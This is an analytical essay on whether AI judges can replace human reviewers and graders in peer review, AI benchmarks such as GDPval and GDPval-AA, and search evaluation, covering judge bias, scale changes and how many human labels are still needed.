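The best argument for AI reviewers is that they can examine every paper closely, faster and more cheaply than people can. Human reviewers miss a great deal. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw researchers had inserted into a paper, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. In AAAI's own test, its multi-stage system found 64% of 783 inserted errors, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt. Language models both created those errors and judged whether the reviews had caught them, and the test included no human reviewers, so the result is better evidence about the value of the multi-stage design than about whether AI outperforms people.

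King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors considered unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that King and Worthington used ChatGPT to judge reviews by Claude and by humans, and that AI models tend to make similar judgments. King and Worthington also asked former editors which reviews they preferred, but Li doubts that editors who hadn't studied the papers closely could judge a review's scientific depth.

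Evidence from journals is mixed. King and Worthington cite a comparison using 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another comparison, using 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

Consistency is a weaker argument for AI reviewers than it first appears, because even a perfectly consistent model would repeat its mistakes. Models' scores also vary between runs. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which models reviewed ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of papers. That test is strict, since a model that gave each paper its usual score 94% of the time would do no better.

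### The case against substitution

The best argument against replacing human reviewers is that AI and human scores aren't equivalent. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. All three models gave higher scores to accepted papers than to rejected ones, but used a narrower range of scores than the humans did. Two of them scored the papers chosen for talks, the conference's top category, lower than humans did. Those papers were chosen partly because of their high human scores, so luck in the human scores explains part of the gap. If the rest comes from the models' narrower range, an outstanding paper would lose points if it were assigned an AI reviewer.

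Human scores also predict acceptance better than AI scores do. Baumann and colleagues compared the two on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human and one AI review. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper would have the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This comparison favours humans, though, because people made the decisions and most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones.

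Li objects that authors in an ordinary review cycle must answer every criticism, and has seen an AI produce more than 30 points about one paper. Surveys have largely missed this practical objection. AAAI authors didn't have to answer the AI reviews point by point, so their approval of those reviews may not carry over to a conference that requires point-by-point answers. Li found no study that tested AI reviews under normal conditions.

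A conference could test substitution by collecting an AI score for every paper and keeping it hidden until all decisions were final. The organisers could then replace one randomly chosen human score on each paper with the AI score and count how many papers would cross the acceptance line. As a baseline, they could repeat this on a sample of papers using an extra human score instead. If the AI scores moved many more papers across the line than the extra human scores did, or mostly moved papers of one kind, the conference should keep AI scores out of its rankings, even if authors find the AI's comments useful.

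## AI benchmarks: from expert graders to model judges

Unlike a conference, which decides on its papers once, an AI benchmark keeps adding new models to the same leaderboard for years. If the organiser changes the evaluator during that time, old and new entries will have scores from different evaluators. Rising scores may then be due to better models, a more lenient evaluator or both.

Tests with an answer key largely avoid this problem. It is greater when models produce spreadsheets, slides and reports, because somebody has to decide how good the work is. Experts are slow and expensive, and readers want a score soon after each new model comes out. Many benchmarks therefore use a language model, usually called a judge, as the evaluator.

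### GDPval's experts and its automated grader

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes a professional about seven hours. One task is to produce a stage plan for a touring band, with numbered lists of the sound inputs and outputs.

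On a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each of the seven models did every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took at least about 2,000 hours, which would cost more than $90,000 at the median wages Patwardhan and colleagues use.

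The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. Its agreement with the experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts. Identical verdicts count as full agreement, opposite verdicts as none, and a tie against a win as half. Two graders flipping coins would agree half the time, so if all the work were evenly matched, the grader would have only about three-quarters of the experts' advantage over chance (15.7 points compared with 20.8).

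The agreement figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader couldn't assess them reliably. Some required internet access or programming languages other than Python, and the grader also had trouble with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

### Why agreement on weak models may not carry over

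Graders are more likely to agree by chance when the model is weak. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, the same calculation gives 52%. A judge tested mostly on weak models can therefore have a high agreement rate and still be poor at comparing strong ones.

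Weak models also make mistakes that are easy to see. In GDPval, Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't deliver it, which almost any judge can notice. As models improve, the remaining mistakes may be ones like a wrong assumption in a financial forecast or an omitted legal risk. A judge that would make the same mistake is unlikely to catch it.

Self-preference is a separate problem, in which a judge favours its own model's work over work that people consider equally good. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found this with summaries. Models they trained to recognise their own writing favoured it more strongly.

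GDPval's automated grader agreed less with experts on capable OpenAI models. This is partly because capable models' work is harder to grade, since experts also agreed less with each other about it. But the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement on other companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest in the test. Self-preference is therefore a likely cause. Lower agreement doesn't show whether the grader favored OpenAI's models or penalized them, so the best evidence would be each model's win rate with the grader minus its win rate with experts.

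### GDPval-AA: the same tasks with AI judges

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the 220 public tasks, called GDPval-AA, and has used AI judges from the start. The judges mostly compare two models' work, whereas OpenAI's experts compared each model's work with a professional's.

GDPval-AA turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the gap between two ratings matters:

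chance that A beats B = 1 / [1 + 10^(−gap/400)]

A 100-point gap in ratings means the stronger model should win about 64% of the time. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change these expected win rates, so the organiser has to fix the scale by giving one model a set rating.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* confirms that both the judges and the scale changed during 2026.

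| Version | Judge | What fixes the scale |
|---|---|---|
| First version, from January | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | The firm's original scale |
| v2, from June | A panel of three leading models | Human experts at 1,000 |
| v2, from September | A new panel: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash | Human experts at 1,000 |
| v2.1, later in September | The same new panel | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1,600 |

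The June update also raised the limit on a model's steps from 100 to 250 and gave models more software, according to the firm. A change in a model's rating could therefore come from the judges, the scale, or better work by the model with the extra steps and software.

Two models show the effect. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,890, which was 121 points ahead of GPT-5.5. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated them at 1,638 and 1,531 on the new scale. Neither model had become worse. Claude's expected win rate against GPT-5.5 went only from 67% to 65%, a change small enough to be chance.

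Readers could find both ratings for a while. The wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* on systems-analysis.ru records that the old leaderboard was still online on 1 July, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,890.

Similar scores on the two scales can be just as misleading. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 1,554 on the first scale, and in July Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, 1,559 on the second. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each scored about 245 points lower on the second scale than on the first. If DeepSeek V4 Pro's score dropped by the same amount, the newer model would be about 250 points ahead and win around 80% of comparisons. This estimate is rough because it relies on two models at the top of the scale, and lower scores may have shifted by a different amount.

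Adding or subtracting a constant can't undo the September change either, because the new rating method accounts for unreliable judges. Suppose a model wins 80% of its comparisons, but the judges pick the wrong winner 10% of the time. Its true win rate is then 87.5%, and its lead grows from 241 points to 338, although no verdict has changed.

| Scores | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GDPval win rates and GDPval-AA ratings | No, because the judges and the opponents are different |
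| First version and v2 | No, although the gap between two models that have both ratings can be compared roughly |
| v2 before and after the new panel | Only with caution, because the scale is the same but the judges aren't |
| v2 and v2.1 | No, although the firm says the order of the models is largely the same |
| Two ratings on the current v2.1 leaderboard | Yes, within their margins of error |

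The third row matters most for a leaderboard, because readers can't see the change from the scores. The firm's version history lists a regrading of all models on another benchmark, CritPt v2, but none on GDPval-AA when its judges changed. According to systems-analysis.ru, the firm also froze each model's GDPval-AA v2 rating when the model joined its overall Intelligence Index. Models that joined before and after the change could therefore have been graded by different judges but ranked together. The firm removed GDPval-AA from the index in October.

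### What the human baseline meant

Claude Opus 4.8 is rated 1,638 on a scale that sets human experts at 1,000, which implies that its work would beat an expert's about 97.5% of the time. A year earlier, OpenAI's expert graders found that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals less than half the time.

Much of that rise may be real progress, since the newer model is much stronger, but the evaluator also changed. AI judges may prefer the style of AI-written work, and the 97.5% comes from a formula, not from a count of direct comparisons with experts. The firm mostly compares models with similar ratings, so its estimate of how a leading model would do against a professional depends heavily on the formula being right at large rating gaps. Having experts compare Claude Opus 4.8's work with professionals' on even 100 tasks would give a margin of error of at most 10 points, enough to distinguish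 97.5% from 75%.

The current scale is anchored to a DeepSeek model, so a rating of 1,600 no longer means 600 points above a professional. The anchor's exact name also matters, because Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the current leaderboard, lists an October release called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 at 1,746.

### Does a panel remove self-preference?

The firm picks one of GDPval-AA's three judges for each comparison instead of having all three vote. This limits each judge's bias to the comparisons it grades, but the other judges can't correct the bias there.

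Suppose each judge picks its own company's model 65% of the time when the two pieces of work are equally good. With a single judge, the models from that judge's company would gain about 108 Elo points. With the panel, only a third of the comparisons would have this bias, so those models would win 55% of the time and gain about 35 points.

When models from two companies on the panel are compared, the companies' advantages cancel out. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each keep the 35-point advantage over DeepSeek, Meta and the Chinese company behind Kimi, none of which is on the panel. The top four models on the current leaderboard are within 28 points of each other, so even this diluted bias could change which one comes first.

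There is some evidence that the real bias is smaller. Models from Meta and Kimi are second and third, within 10 points of the leader. Artificial Analysis also tested for self-preference on a legal benchmark with a different panel of judges and found little. But those judges checked each document against a list of specific requirements, which leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two reports.

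Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, rather than the full panel, judges every comparison that involves audio or video files, so no other judges would reduce any advantage it gives Google's models on those tasks.

Using a panel makes scores harder to compare if different judges assess different models. On its AA-Briefcase benchmark, the firm has the same judge assess a given item on the marking list for every model, so a strict judge affects all models equally on that item. Organisers can adopt this rule at no extra cost.

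### A switch with restated scores

In August 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the AI graders on three other benchmarks. Until then, GPT-4o had graded one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that all published results now use the new grader, that most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and that the largest increase was 2.7 points.

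Restating every score was the right approach, because readers don't have to compare results from the old grader with results from the new one. The small change is also plausible, since these graders mostly check an answer against a known correct one.

But the index can hide larger changes on a single benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam made up 12% of it, so a 5-point change there would move the index by only 0.6 points. The firm also updated the tasks and grading of a fourth benchmark on the same day, so the change in the index doesn't isolate the effect of the new grader. Publishing the old and new scores for each benchmark would have isolated that effect.

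### The dispute over search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about the same switch. At TREC, a long-running evaluation programme of the US standards agency NIST, teams submit ranked search results for the same queries, and human assessors decide which documents are relevant. Other researchers reuse these judgments for years, so mistakes in them can affect many later comparisons.

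*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay et al., 2024) compared human and AI judgments on 77 submissions from 19 teams. The two ranked the submissions in much the same order, although the human assessors were stricter. This is strong evidence in favour of using AI judgments to separate good search methods from bad ones cheaply.

In *LLM-Based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) object that the agreement is weaker among the best systems, the ones researchers most want to compare. As with the Physics Olympiad papers, a high overall correlation can hide this. Kendall's tau, the usual measure, is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 77 submissions form 2,926 pairs, only 45 of them within the top ten. If the AI ordered the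 top ten at random and got every other pair right, tau would still be about 0.98.

Their other main objection is circularity, which arises when a search system uses a language model to choose its results and the same model then judges them. Suppose systems A and B each return ten documents. The model considers all ten of A's relevant, but people would accept only eight. People would accept nine of B's, but the model accepts only seven. People would therefore prefer B by 9 to 8, while the AI judge would prefer A by 10 to 7. This can happen without any cheating by the team behind A, since using a language model to reorder search results is a normal method.

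Soboroff (2024), a researcher at NIST, argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that if a model's judgments define the right answers, no system can score better than that model. A better system would lose points wherever it correctly disagreed with the judge.

Human assessors also disagree and make mistakes, but a search system can't normally consult them before submitting its results. AI judgments seem good enough for developing a system and for ruling out weak ones. Organisers still need human judgments to decide which of the top systems is best, and they should at least require teams to disclose which models they used.

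The same circularity can affect tests of AI agents. In one GDPval experiment, OpenAI had GPT-5 produce four versions of its work and used a GPT-5 judge to choose the best. Experts then independently compared the chosen versions with professionals' work. If the GPT-5-based grader had given the final verdicts instead, part of any measured improvement could have come from the same model both choosing and grading the work.

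### How many human labels an AI judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, methods such as prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

The reason is easiest to see with right-or-wrong answers. Suppose AI verdicts are free and unlimited, and r is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the correct ones. Each human label is then worth 1/(1 − r²) labels, which is Arawjo's formula for the effective number when the AI has scored a very large set. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, and suppose the judge's verdicts are also right with probability p. The correlation is highest when all the judge's errors go in one direction, with the judge rejecting right answers but never accepting wrong ones.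 In that case:

r² = 1 − 1/(2p)

1/(1 − r²) = 2p

Since p can't exceed 1, each human label is worth at most two.

If the model and the AI judge are both right 90% of the time, each human label used with the judge gives at most as much information as 1.8 human labels alone. An organiser who needed 1,000 human labels without the judge would still need about 556 with it. If the judge passed as many wrong answers as it failed right ones, the organiser would need about 800.

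The result assumes that the human labels are correct, the judge is better than guessing, and the goal is to estimate the model's average accuracy. Most importantly, it assumes that the judge is no better at checking answers than the model is at producing them. This is likely when a new model is stronger than any available judge, but not when checking is much easier than answering. For example, if a judge with an answer key grades 98% of answers correctly, the model answers 70% correctly, and the judge's errors are balanced, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by about 90%.

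GDPval doesn't fit the theorem exactly, because its experts express preferences and often disagree, but the formula for the value of a label still applies. If the work is evenly matched and there are no ties, the automated grader's 65.7% agreement with experts corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, so using it would save only about 10% of the expert comparisons needed to estimate a win rate. Even using a second expert, with 70.8% agreement, would save only about 17%. An organiser who wants to know how experts would rate a new model still has to pay for most of the expert grading.

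### Keeping human judges when success is rare

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses human graders throughout. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The projects include design, video and architecture work, which is hard for a language model to inspect.

Human judges are especially valuable when most attempts fail. Suppose agents succeed on 3% of projects. An AI judge that recognises every success but wrongly accepts 5% of the failures would report a success rate of about 8%. If an organiser switched from people to this judge, the agents' success rate would appear to have more than doubled.

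Remote Labor Index results from 2026 can be compared with the original ones only if people still judged the work by the same standard. The percentage alone can't show that, so anyone who publishes a new score should say who judged the work.

### How to re-score a leaderboard

Trend scoring also works for a leaderboard, with the new judge assessing the old models' outputs.

1. Save every model's complete output, including its files, along with the old judge's verdicts. Running an old model again isn't a substitute, because the new output may differ.
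2. Select outputs from weak, average and strong models and from every company with a model on the judging panel. For pairwise comparisons, keep the same pairs.
3. Have both judges assess the same outputs before changing the tasks, the time limits or the scale. If the old judge is a language model, this has to happen before its provider retires it.
4. Have experts assess a random sample of the same comparisons, with extra ones among the strongest models. The two AI judges may agree with each other and both be wrong.
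5. Publish both series of scores, with the average difference for each company and for weak and strong models.
6. Re-score the whole leaderboard with the new judge. If some old outputs no longer exist, list those entries separately.

Suppose a benchmark reports win rates against professionals. Models A and B have scores from both judges, while C arrived after the switch.

| Model | Old judge | New judge |
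|---|---|---|
| A, from 2025 | 40% | 46% |
| B, from early 2026 | 50% | 58% |
| C, from late 2026 | – | 62% |

The original scores show a 12-point improvement from B to C. With the new judge, the improvement is 4 points, so the other 8 come from the switch. The gap between A and B also differs by judge, at 10 points with one and 12 with the other, so subtracting a constant from C's score would only approximate the score the old judge would have given.

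The number of comparisons needed depends on how often the judges disagree. If they choose different winners in 30% of comparisons, estimating the difference between their win rates for one model to within 5 percentage points takes about 460 comparisons, and somewhat more if several come from the same task. Two AI judges can do this quickly. If the old judges are experts who spend an hour on each comparison, they need at least 460 hours for each model.

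An organiser who can't afford that for every model can concentrate the expert work on the top few, where the order matters most and AI judges are least reliable. The expert series will then have fewer entries and wider margins of error than the AI series, but it should still continue after the switch. Without it, nobody can tell whether experts would also have given the later models higher scores.
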